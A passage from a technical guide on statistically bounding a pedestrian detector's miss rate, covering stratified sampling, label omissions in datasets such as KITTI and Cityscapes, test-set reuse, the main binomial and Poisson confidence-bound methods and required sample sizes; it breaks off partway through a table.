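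With equal numbers of trials per stratum, the overall estimate depends heavily on single misses in dry daylight. One such miss contributes 164 of the 244 estimated misses. Without it the overall estimate would have been 0.16%, and with one more it would have been 0.82%. Equal numbers are good for comparing conditions, but an estimate of the overall rate needs more trials in dry daylight. The binomial formula from the first section applies within each stratum but not to the weighted total.

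The developers must sort the recordings into strata before they draw the sample. They can use the clock and the rain sensor to identify night and rain, and a person can pick out children with a quick look. Sorting mistakes do not bias the overall estimate. A short adult sorted among the children keeps a weight of 2, because that encounter had a 50% chance of selection.

### Label error

Labellers overlook pedestrians too. Suppose that in the running example they overlooked 5 pedestrians whom the detector also missed. The detector then had 7 misses in 1,005 encounters, rather than the recorded 2 in 1,000. Its observed miss rate was 0.70%, above the 95% upper bound of 0.63% calculated from the recorded labels. The upper bound for the corrected counts is about 1.3%. A larger sample with equally poor labels would not help, because the number of overlooked pedestrians would grow too.

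Comparing the labels with the detector's reports reveals only some of these omissions. If the detector reports a pedestrian whom the labellers overlooked, the report looks like a false alarm, and a reviewer who checks it will find the person. If the detector also missed the pedestrian, there is no disagreement to check. This kind of review therefore corrects the number of false alarms but leaves the observed miss rate too low.

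Other label errors raise the observed miss rate. If a labeller marks a shop-window mannequin as a pedestrian, a detector that correctly ignores it is scored as having missed a pedestrian. Developers have a reason to look for these errors, which introduces another bias. If they re-examine only the two recorded misses and drop one as doubtful, they halve the miss rate without looking for any error that would increase it. A fair review also covers a random sample of the road that labellers marked as empty.

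The five overlooked pedestrians are only 0.5% of the 1,005, and widely used datasets omit a far larger share of their objects. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four of these datasets in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. Experts then counted every visible object in 500 or 600 images from each dataset. The original labels lacked 11.1% of the objects in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and 41.5% in KITTI. They lacked between 13% and 19% in COCO and Pascal VOC, two collections of everyday photographs. The new labels still lacked 3.8% in Cityscapes and 11.6% in KITTI.

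The KITTI figure includes objects in the dataset's unlabelled regions, and many of the missing objects are small. In a separate count, Penquitt and colleagues included only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was clear to most annotators. The missing objects in that count equalled 3.6% of the original number of labels in Cityscapes and 2.4% in KITTI, still five to seven times the share that invalidated the bound in the example.

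Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had already checked 1,497 KITTI images for pedestrians alone. These images had 896 original pedestrian labels. Under the study's default criteria, the original annotators had missed 228 pedestrians and drawn badly placed boxes around another 156. The share of missing or misplaced labels ranged from 18% to 49%, depending on the smallest pedestrian size counted, how sure the annotators had to be, and whether unlabelled regions were included.

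Such omissions can change which detector scores best. In the 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors by average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that accounts for both misses and false alarms. On KITTI, the leading detector, which had been trained on the original labels, fell from 78.5 on those labels to 27.3 on the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. Rankings changed much less on the other datasets.

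The likely explanation is that a detector trained on labels that leave out small pedestrians learns to leave them out as well. It then tends to miss the same people the labellers overlooked. Because those people are not in the labels, these misses are not counted, and the measured miss rate is too low.

### Finding the pedestrians nobody labelled

In double annotation, two people label the same recording separately, and a third person resolves any disagreements, which is called adjudication. The two annotators should not see each other's labels or the detector's output, because people tend to confirm what they are shown. Penquitt and colleagues measured this tendency by asking for an object's class with and without a suggested answer. The suggestion raised the share of people who chose that answer by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects, but the researchers found no such effect in KITTI.

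More annotators find more objects. For the KITTI pedestrians, Penquitt and colleagues had three people draw boxes around every human they could find, and three others mark each human with a point before drawing the box. Eleven people then judged whether each box contained a real human, and eleven judged what the person was doing. Disputed boxes went to more people, and the average box received 48 answers. A check of 200 images suggested that the labels still missed about 0.5% of the pedestrians. This is also the share in the running example, so even a procedure this elaborate can't rule that example out.

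Less careful relabelling can add errors. When eleven people answered only the question "Is the object a pedestrian?", they introduced several hundred new ones. Software that searches for label errors can't fully replace careful relabelling. The methods that Penquitt and colleagues tried missed up to 66% of the errors, mainly because they rely on object detectors, which can't flag a pedestrian they failed to detect.

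A second sensor can serve as a reference if it fails in different situations from the first. A laser scanner, for example, provides its own light and can detect a person whom a camera misses in the dark. It is a poor reference for a detector that uses the same scanner, since one weak reflection could hide a pedestrian from both the detector and the reference. Labellers, unlike the detector, can also wind the recording forward. A pedestrian who is a few dark pixels at 60 metres may be obvious three seconds later, and labellers can trace the person back to the earlier frames.

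Capture–recapture, a method from wildlife biology, estimates how many objects both annotators overlooked. Suppose the first annotator marks *a* pedestrians, the second marks *b*, and *m* pedestrians appear in both sets. If the two work independently, the second finds the same share of the first one's pedestrians as of all pedestrians, so *m*/*a* ≈ *b*/*N*. The estimated total is therefore

*N* ≈ *a* · *b* / *m*.

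The estimate depends heavily on the annotators' detections being independent, and working separately isn't enough to ensure this. Suppose a recording shows 1,000 pedestrians. Both annotators find the 960 who are easy to see, and each has an even chance of finding each of the other 40, who wear dark clothes at night. On average, both find 10 of the 40, each finds another 10 alone, and neither finds the last 10. Each annotator has then marked 980 pedestrians, with 970 in common, so the formula gives a total of 980 × 980 / 970 = 990.1. Together they have marked 990, so the estimated number missed is 0.1, but the actual number is 10.

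The formula fails because a pedestrian who is hard for one annotator to see is also hard for the other. Applied only to the pedestrians in dark clothes, it gives 20 × 20 / 10 = 40, which is right. Analysts should therefore apply it separately to groups that are about equally hard to see, and treat the result as a lower estimate if difficulty still varies within a group. Letting later annotators see the earlier marks and add what is missing finds more objects, but analysts can't use the formula on those labels because they are no longer independent.

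The developers can also audit the labels by having experts check a random part of the recordings much more carefully. If the audit covers *n* pedestrians and finds that none were left unlabelled, the 95% upper bound on the share of omissions is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is approximately ln(20)/*n*, or 3.0/*n*. A clean audit of 300 pedestrians therefore only bounds the share of omissions at 1%. A cautious developer would then assume that the labels omitted ten pedestrians and that the detector missed them all, which makes 12 misses in 1,010 encounters, or 1.2%. The upper bound on the miss rate for those counts is higher than 1.2%, and the audit's 5% chance of error adds to that of the main bound.

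### Using the same test set again

Developers usually test more than one version of a detector. Suppose they test 100 versions on the same 1,000 encounters and keep the best. Suppose also that each version has a true miss rate of 0.4%, as in the coverage example in the first section, and that their misses are independent of one another. Any one version has only a 1.8% chance of recording no misses, which would make its bound too low. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about 84%, so the bound for the version they keep would be too low far more often than the 5% of tests that the procedure is meant to allow.

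The union bound corrects this, provided the developers chose the 100 versions before seeing any results. Each version gets an error probability of 0.05/100 = 0.0005. The factor for a test without errors rises from ln(20) = 3.0 to ln(2,000) = 7.6, and the bound rises from 0.30% to 0.76%. The factor grows slowly after that, to 16.8 for a million versions.

Reusing a test set is more dangerous when each result influences the next version. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compares the two cases for *k* models and *n* test examples. If developers choose the models in advance, the largest gap between observed and true error rates is on the order of √(log *k* / *n*), but a simple adaptive strategy can produce a gap of √(*k*/*n*). For 100 models and 50,000 examples, this is roughly 4.5 percentage points instead of 1, ignoring constants. One such strategy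 is to test many random variants, keep those that score slightly better than chance, and combine their predictions by vote. Each score contains a little information about the correct answers in the test set, and the vote combines that information.

Mania and colleagues extend the union bound to adaptive testing by counting every model that the developers could have reached. A test on 1,000 encounters has 1,001 possible results, from 0 to 1,000 misses, so nine earlier tests could have led to any of 1,001⁹ tenth versions. Covering all of them raises the factor to about 65, and the bound for a test without misses exceeds 6%.

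Telling the developers less reduces this penalty. Suppose an independent tester reports only whether a version had no misses, and the developers stop at the first success. Their tenth version can depend only on the fact that nine versions failed, so they could have reached only ten versions in total. The factor is then ln(200) = 5.3, and the bound is 0.53%. This bound holds only if the tester doesn't show the developers the missed pedestrians.

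Early accounts suggested that reusing test data did serious harm in practice. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, cited Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test data throughout the competition, but the final ranking uses another part. According to the paper, the two scores frequently showed significant overfitting, meaning that models did better on the reused part than on fresh data.

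Five years later, however, a systematic study of 120 Kaggle competitions found little to no sign of overfitting from reuse (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*). Even among the highest-scoring entries, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions were competitions with very small test sets or data that had not been split at random. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that differences between populations are a more pressing problem, and image classifiers do lose accuracy on newly collected test sets.

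Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of choosing a model on the test set. In each run they trained 30 versions with different hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. They then compared the version that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a smaller language task, but it hardly changed the ranking of the network designs. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs it made no difference, nearly always because both methods picked the same version. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization (2025)*, which reanalysed earlier tuning experiments, likewise found no harm from this kind of selection in about 60% of runs.

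One reason for the mild effect is that models resemble one another. Mania and colleagues compared 66 image classifiers and found that, on average, a pair was both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Testing many similar models gives fewer chances of a lucky score than testing the same number of independent ones. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, also show that a reused test set is harder to overfit when there are many possible labels. A detector that decides only between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" has little of that protection.

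These findings are more reassuring for choosing the best of several detectors, which requires only a stable ranking, than for bounding the error rate in a safety claim. The best CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 4.6%, so an inflation of 0.11 points hardly matters, but the same inflation would be more than half of the 0.2% miss rate in the running example. The inflation may differ for a pedestrian detector, but chance variation is larger relative to the rate when errors are rare.

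Detailed feedback may also weaken the protection. Allouah and Duchi prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) that the test set size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria on which developers receive scores, until it reaches the size needed for unrestricted adaptive testing. They also attacked four benchmarks for language models. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, it ranked first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 49% of trials on average. When it also saw the task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on all tasks, this rose to 95%. The attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. Separate miss rates for night, rain and children are such feedback, so it is safer to withhold them until the detector is final.

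The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning each one into validation data after use. Developers can then tune on the old sets as often as they like and keep an unused one for the version they plan to release. If that version fails and they study its errors to fix it, the next version needs a new, unused test set.

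## Computing the bound from the counted errors

The developers in the running example counted 2 misses in 1,000 encounters. For these counts, the 95% upper bound on the true miss rate ranges from 0.43% to 4.1%, depending on the method. All the methods assume the encounters are independent draws from one population. They differ in how they calculate the effect of chance on the count, and only some guarantee 95% coverage.

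In the formulas below, *k* is the number of errors, *n* the number of trials and *p̂* = *k*/*n* the observed error rate. The upper bound is *U*, and α is the permitted probability that *U* falls below the true error rate. In the example, α is 0.05. A standard normal variable exceeds *z* with probability α, so *z* is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. Most software returns two-sided intervals. As *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) explains, the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval with equal tails is a one-sided 95% bound, so developers can request the 90% interval and use only its upper end.

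### The Wald interval

The observed error rate varies between samples with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If a test produces many errors, the observed rate also follows a normal distribution closely. The Wald method, which most introductory courses teach, puts the observed rate in place of the unknown *p* and adds *z* standard deviations:

*U* = *p̂* + *z* · √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

For the running example this gives 0.002 + 1.645 × 0.00141 = 0.0043, or 0.43%.

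The formula's weakness is that it uses the observed rate twice. If the developers happen to see too few misses, they start from a rate that is too low and also underestimate the standard deviation. If they see no misses, the estimated standard deviation and the bound are both zero, as if the detector were perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows such intervals shrinking to zero width for language models tested on a real benchmark of 20 questions.

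The percentile bootstrap has the same weakness. It draws many new samples with replacement from the test results and computes the bound from the spread of their error rates. If the test results contain no errors, neither do the new samples, so the bound is zero.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated an extreme case with 10 trials and a true accuracy of 95%. The two-sided 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy in only 40% of samples. About 60% of such samples contain no errors (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and for these the interval has zero width at 100%, so it excludes the true accuracy.

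A larger sample does not reliably improve the coverage of the Wald interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage of the two-sided 95% Wald interval at a true rate of 0.5%. It rises to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one error, which are about 15% of all samples. For these, the interval ends at about 2.96/*n*, which is just above 0.5% with 591 trials and just below it with 592, so the extra trial makes the interval miss the true rate.

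Textbooks often allow the Wald interval if *np* and *n*(1 − *p*) are both at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues object that nobody can check this condition, because *p* is unknown. They also prove that the condition isn't enough, because even when both numbers are at least 10, the lowest coverage tends to 92.6% or less as the sample grows.

### Wilson and Agresti–Coull

The Wilson method, from 1927, uses the standard deviation that belongs to each candidate rate *p*. It keeps a candidate if the observed rate lies no more than *z* of those standard deviations below it. The bound is the highest candidate it keeps, which solves

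(*p* − *p̂*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = *z*.

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, and its larger root is

*U* = [*k* + *z*²/2 + *z* · √(*n* · *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) + *z*²/4)] / (*n* + *z*²).

For 2 misses in 1,000, the Wilson upper bound is 0.60%. At a true miss rate of 0.60%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of 0.245 percentage points, whereas the Wald formula uses 0.141. With no misses, the Wilson bound is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), or 0.27%. Phan and colleagues chose a Wilson interval for their safety classifier because good classifiers have error rates close to zero, where Wald intervals are unreliable.

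Alan Agresti and Brent Coull proposed a simpler version in 1998. Their method adds *z*²/2 errors and *z*²/2 correct trials to the data, then applies the Wald formula to the new totals. For a two-sided 95% interval, *z*² is about 4, so the method adds about two of each. For the one-sided bound in the example, it adds 1.35 of each, which gives 3.35 errors in 1,002.7 trials and a bound of 0.63%.

### Clopper–Pearson

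The Clopper–Pearson method uses the binomial distribution itself and needs no normal approximation. For each candidate miss rate, one calculates how often a detector with that rate would record two misses or fewer in 1,000 encounters:

| Candidate miss rate | Probability of two misses or fewer |
|---|---|
| 0.50% | 12.4% |
| 0.60% | 6.1% |
| 0.63% | 4.9% |
| 0.70% | 2.9% |

An exact binomial test at the 5% level rejects every candidate for which this probability is below 5%. The bound is the rate at which it equals 5%, and in general it is the *U* that solves

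Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) · *U*^*i* · (1 − *U*)^(*n* − *i*) = α.

For the running example, *U* is 0.628%. The calculation is easier with the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1. Suppose one simulates each trial by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and counts a miss if the number is below *p*. There are more than *k* misses exactly when the (*k* + 1)-th smallest number is below *p*, and that number follows a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*. The bound is therefore a quantile of this distribution,

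*U* = B(1 − α; *k* + 1, *n* − *k*),

where B(*q*; *a*, *b*) is the value below which a beta variable with parameters *a* and *b* falls with probability *q*. In a spreadsheet the example is BETA.INV(0.95, 3, 998). If there are no errors, the formula reduces to *U* = 1 − α^(1/*n*), or 0.30% for 1,000 trials.

The coverage is never below 95% because, for any true rate *p*, the bound is too low only if the test rejects *p*. The test rejects *p* only when the probability, under *p*, of the observed count or a smaller one is below 5%.

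No other rule can give a smaller upper bound for any count and keep this guarantee, provided that its bound never decreases as the number of errors increases. Suppose another rule gave 0.60% for two misses. It would then give at most 0.60% for zero misses or one. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.61% would produce two or fewer misses in 5.7% of tests, so the other rule's bound would be too low more often than the guarantee allows.

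Other two-sided exact intervals are shorter. *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* (Agresti and Min, 2001) recommends inverting one two-sided test instead of two one-sided tests with half the error probability each. The resulting intervals need not divide the error probability equally between their ends, so the upper end of a 90% interval is not necessarily a 95% bound. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) lists other drawbacks. For example, one of the methods can give a 90% interval that lies partly outside the 95% interval.

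Some studies report error bars of one standard deviation, which corresponds to a confidence level of about 68%. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) does this with Clopper–Pearson intervals and keeps their unequal upper and lower halves. This is a sensible way to plot measurements, but the upper end is only an 84% one-sided bound, which would be 0.46% for the running example.

### A Bayesian bound with a Jeffreys prior

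A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true error rate before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters *k* + *a* and *n* − *k* + *b*. Its 95% quantile is a 95% credible bound, which means that, given the prior, the true rate lies below it with 95% probability. As the first section showed, one can't say this about a confidence bound.

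The Jeffreys prior, a common choice when developers don't want to include earlier knowledge, sets both parameters to 1/2. The bound is then

*U* = B(1 − α; *k* + 1/2, *n* − *k* + 1/2),

or 0.55% for the running example. A uniform prior, with both parameters equal to 1, gives 0.628%, the same as Clopper–Pearson to three decimals.

So even priors that statisticians describe as uninformative affect the result when errors are rare. The Jeffreys prior assigns a probability of 2% to true miss rates below 0.1%, and the uniform prior only 0.1%. Developers who report a credible bound should name the prior. (Priors based on real evidence about earlier detectors have a much larger effect, and a later section discusses them.)

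Setting *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 gives the Clopper–Pearson formula. It adds half an error more and half a correct trial less than the Jeffreys formula does, and the extra half error accounts for nearly all of the difference between 0.63% and 0.55%.

### The Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds

Papers on machine-learning theory often replace the exact binomial probability with a simpler expression that is never smaller. The Chernoff bound does this with Markov's inequality, which states that a positive random quantity reaches a value *c* with a probability of at most its mean divided by *c*. For any positive number *s*, the number of errors *K* is at most *k* exactly when e^(−*sK*) is at least e^(−*sk*), so

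P(*K* ≤ *k*) ≤ e^(*sk*) · (1 − *p* + *p* · e^(−*s*))^*n*.

For rates *p* above *p̂*, the value of *s* that makes the right-hand side smallest gives

P(*K* ≤ *k*) ≤ e^(−*n* · D(*p̂*‖*p*)), with D(*p̂*‖*p*) = *p̂* · ln(*p̂*/*p*) + (1 − *p̂*) · ln((1 − *p̂*)/(1 − *p*)).

D is the relative entropy, a measure of how different two probabilities are. Setting the right-hand side equal to α yields the upper bound, the value of *U* above *p̂* for which

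*n* · D(*p̂*‖*U*) = ln(1/α).

A computer can solve this quickly, and for the running example the bound is 0.77%. If there are no errors, the relative entropy is −ln(1 − *p*) and the inequality becomes exact, so the bound is 0.30%, the same as Clopper–Pearson.

Hoeffding's inequality simplifies the expression further. Since D(*p̂*‖*p*) is never less than 2(*p* − *p̂*)², one can put the latter in its place and solve for the bound by hand:

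*U* = *p̂* + √(ln(1/α) / (2*n*))

This gives 0.002 + 0.0387 = 0.0407, or 4.1%. The margin added to the observed rate depends only on the sample size and the confidence level, so it must be large enough for the most variable case, a detector that misses half of all pedestrians. The standard deviation of a single trial in that case is 0.5, about eleven times its value at a miss rate of 0.2%.

Unlike the binomial formulas, Hoeffding's inequality also applies to averages of scores that can take any value between 0 and 1. But its intervals are still needlessly wide. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) found that, for scores that measure how well a model outlines an organ or tumour, Hoeffding intervals for the mean were typically more than three times as wide as ordinary ones. The empirical Bernstein inequality, a variant that uses the observed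 variance, did better from about 200 images on, but with 2,000 images its intervals were still more than twice as wide as ordinary ones.

### Why the results differ

The bounds below come from the formulas above. The last column has the same observed miss rate, 0.2%, but ten times as many encounters.

| Method | 0 misses in 1,000 | 2 misses in 1,000 | 20 misses in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% | 0.43% | 0.27% |
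| Jeffreys | 0.19% | 0.55% | 0.28% |
| Wilson | 0.27% | 0.60% | 0.29% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.30% | 0.63% | 0.29% |
| Agresti–Coull | 0.33% | 0.63% | 0.29% |
| Chernoff | 0.30% | 0.77% | 0.33% |
| Hoeffding | 3.9% | 4.1% | 1.4% |

The first five methods nearly agree once there are 20 misses. Their agreement depends on the number of errors rather than the number of trials, so the choice of method can still matter in a very large test of a good detector.

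The high results at the bottom of the table come from replacing the exact probability with a simpler upper bound. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.63% would record two misses or fewer in 5% of tests. The Chernoff inequality limits this figure only to at most 13.5%, and Hoeffding's only to at most 96%. Both bounds are valid, but there is no reason to use them for a plain count of errors, because a spreadsheet can calculate the exact bound.

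### Errors per hour or per kilometre

False alarms have no natural number of trials, so developers count them per hour or per kilometre. If they occur independently of one another and at a constant average rate λ, the number in *T* hours follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ*T*. The exact upper bound comes from the same argument as Clopper–Pearson. It is the rate at which *k* events or fewer would have a probability of α:

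Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) e^(−λ*T*) · (λ*T*)^*i* / *i*! = α

The solution is λ = *m*/*T*, where *m* is half the (1 − α) quantile of a chi-squared distribution with 2(*k* + 1) degrees of freedom. For 95% confidence, *m* has these values:

| Events counted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* | 3.00 | 4.74 | 6.30 | 7.75 | 10.51 | 16.96 | 19.44 |

The pedestrian detector raised 12 false alarms in 400 kilometres, or 3 per 100 kilometres. The upper bound is 19.44/400, or 4.9 per 100 kilometres. Its two misses in 10,000 hours of driving give an upper bound of 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ misses per hour.

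Dividing *m* by the number of trials is also a good approximation to the Clopper–Pearson bound when errors are rare. For 2 misses in 1,000 encounters, it gives 0.630%, while the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.628%.

The assumption of independent events often fails for false alarms. If low sun sets off five of them within a minute, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Developers can count such a burst as one event if they set the rule for doing so in advance. A later section covers linked errors in general.

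### How often the bounds hold

Several research groups have measured the coverage of these methods by simulation. Anglin's study covers text classifiers with 10 to 250 labelled examples and true success rates from 50% to 95%. The two-sided 95% Wald intervals had coverage consistently below 95%. Wilson coverage was mostly within 2.5 percentage points of 95% but fell to 89% in one extreme case, with 11 examples and a success rate of 95%. Agresti–Coull coverage was never below 92.5%. The Clopper–Pearson intervals were almost always above 95%. (In theory they can't be below it, so the exceptions are presumably simulation noise.)

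Bowyer and colleagues simulated small evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, then simulated 200 tests of each accuracy at each test size, which ranged from 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy in 92.5% of tests. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to 95% even in the smallest tests. Bowyer and colleagues recommend these two and consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide.

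André and colleagues fitted a smooth distribution to the real outputs of 19 models on each of 12 medical image classification tasks, treated it as the true distribution, and drew 10,000 samples of each size from it. With samples of 10 images, median coverage for accuracy was close to 95% for the Wilson interval and 91% for the percentile bootstrap. From about 25 images on, the difference hardly mattered. Wald intervals performed poorly, and Clopper–Pearson coverage was systematically above 95%.

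These studies agree well, but they provide little evidence about a detector that rarely fails. The lowest error rate in Anglin's simulations is 5%, or 25 times the observed miss rate in the running example. In the simulations of Bowyer and colleagues, only about one in 100 true accuracies corresponds to an error rate below 1%. All three studies also use two-sided intervals, which can have the right overall coverage even when they miss the true value too often on one side and too rarely on the other. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) warns that good one-sided intervals can be even harder to construct, because the distribution of the observed rate is skewed.

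No simulation is necessary to fill this gap, because the coverage at any true miss rate is a sum of binomial probabilities. For one-sided 95% bounds from 1,000 encounters, the results are:

| True miss rate | Wald | Jeffreys | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2% | 86% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.28% | 77% | 94% | 94% | 100% |
| 0.4% | 91% | 91% | 98% | 98% |
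| 0.6% | 85% | 94% | 98% | 98% |

The coverage jumps because a small increase in the true miss rate can push it above the bound for a given number of misses, and the bound then fails in every test with that number. The Jeffreys bound for a test without misses is 0.192%. It always holds if the true miss rate is just below 0.192%, but if the rate is just above, it fails in every test without misses, which is about 15% of all tests. For the same reason, the Wilson bound has its lowest coverage, 93%, when the true miss rate is just above 0.27%.

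### Guaranteed or average coverage

Statisticians disagree about whether such dips matter. An exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, and so exceeds 95% at most of them. An approximate method's coverage can dip below 95% at some rates and rise above it at others, so that it averages about 95%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), which studies the share of relevant documents that a search finds, calls the approximate method preferable for some applications. In its example with 20 trials, the two-sided 95% Wilson interval has an average coverage of 95.3%.

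The main argument for average coverage is that guaranteeing coverage wastes information. Averaged over true miss rates between 0% and 1% in the running example, the Jeffreys bound has a coverage of about 95.5% and the Clopper–Pearson bound about 98%. Someone who computes hundreds of intervals for different classifiers would be right about as often as intended with the Jeffreys method, and would get tighter bounds. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* therefore argues against aiming for guaranteed coverage. One compromise, from Thulin's *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012), is to shorten the Clopper–Pearson interval until its mean coverage is close to the stated level.

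Average coverage depends on which true rates one averages over. A credible bound has an average coverage of exactly 95% if the true rates are distributed according to its prior, but nobody has shown that the miss rates of pedestrian detectors follow a Jeffreys distribution. A particular detector also has only one true miss rate. If coverage dips at that rate, higher coverage at other rates does not make the detector's bound more reliable.

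The Clopper–Pearson method's guarantee is worth having for a safety claim. Suppose an authority requires a miss rate of at most 0.2%, and accepts a detector if its 95% upper bound from 1,000 encounters is below that. With the Jeffreys method, a detector with no misses passes, since its bound is 0.19%. But a detector with a true miss rate slightly above 0.2% has no misses in 13.5% of tests, so the authority would accept it nearly three times as often as the 5% it meant to allow. With the Clopper–Pearson method, the bound for a test without misses is 0.30%, so no detector could pass, which is right because 1,000 encounters aren't enough to support the claim.

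The extra width requires some additional testing. Thulin shows that the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is longer than the Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti–Coull intervals by about 1/*n* on average, or 0.1 percentage points for 1,000 trials. In one of his examples, with an error rate of 5% and a target length of 5 percentage points, the Clopper–Pearson interval needs 329 trials. Without the 1/*n* term, the same formula gives about 292. In the running example, the developers would need about 140 more encounters with no misses to lower the Clopper–Pearson bound from 0.63% to the Jeffreys value of 0.55%.

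Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider than the Bayesian intervals that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, but part of the extra width doesn't affect a safety claim, which needs only an upper bound. For 2 misses in 1,000, the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.024% to 0.72%, and the Bayesian interval from a uniform prior runs from 0.062% to 0.72%. The upper ends agree, so the extra width in this example is at the lower end.

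The choice between Wilson and Clopper–Pearson changes the bound in the example by only 4%, while the five overlooked pedestrians in the previous section doubled it. The guarantee also depends on the trials being independent. Developers should choose the method before they see the results, because the stated confidence level no longer holds if they try several and report the lowest bound.

| Purpose | Suitable method |
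|---|---|
| Upper bound on an error rate in a safety claim | Clopper–Pearson |
| Upper bound on errors per hour or per kilometre | Exact Poisson bound |
| Error bars for comparing many detectors | Wilson, or Agresti–Coull for quick calculations |
| Probability that the true rate is below a given value | Bayesian bound with a stated prior |
| Average of a score between 0 and 1, with guaranteed coverage | Hoeffding, or empirical Bernstein for larger samples |
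| Mathematical proof that needs a simple formula | Chernoff or Hoeffding |

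## How many labelled samples a target rate requires

A test of 1,000 encounters is too small to show that a detector's miss rate is below 0.2%, even if the detector misses none of them. Developers can work out in advance how many encounters a test needs.

### A test with no errors

Let *p* be the target rate and α the permitted chance of passing a detector whose true rate is *p* or worse. A detector with a true rate of exactly *p* gets through *n* independent trials without an error with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and a worse detector does so less often. The test is long enough if

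(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ α.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*).

A target of 0.2% at 95% confidence requires 1,497 encounters without an error. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3.0, so the requirement is about 3/*p*, which is known as the rule of three. Conversely, a test of *n* trials without errors gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the error rate. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

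If the plan allows some errors, the 3 gives way to the Poisson multipliers from the previous section, 4.7 for one error and 6.3 for two. (The last two columns below are rounded to three digits.)

| Target rate | 95%, no errors | 99%, no errors | 95%, one error | 95%, two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 473 | 628 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,740 | 6,290 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,400 | 63,000 |
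| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 | 474,000 | 630,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 4.74 million | 6.30 million |

A target ten times stricter takes ten times the data, while going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about half as much again.

The harm calculation for the pedestrian detector led to a target of 2 × 10⁻⁶ misses per encounter. Showing that the detector meets this target at 95% confidence takes 1.5 million encounters without a miss. At one critical encounter every ten hours, that is 15 million hours of driving, or 17 years for a hundred cars driving continuously.

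These figures are for showing that a rate lies below a limit, and measuring the rate itself takes more samples. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) calculates that estimating a rate of 10⁻⁶ to within half its value takes about 15 to 17.5 million trials, depending on the type of interval.

### The chance of passing

The rule of three gives the shortest test that a bad detector will probably fail, but a good detector will often fail it too. Suppose the true error rate is *r* times the target *p*. Since the test has ln(1/α)/*p* trials, the chance of no errors is about e^(−*r* · ln(1/α)), or α^*r*. At 95% confidence, a detector with half the target rate has a 0.05^0.5, or 22%, chance of passing, and one with a tenth of the target rate has a 74% chance.

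Plans that allow errors are longer, but they separate good detectors from bad ones better:

| Errors allowed | Trials | Passes at the target rate | At half of it | At a quarter | At a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*p* | 5% | 22% | 47% | 74% |
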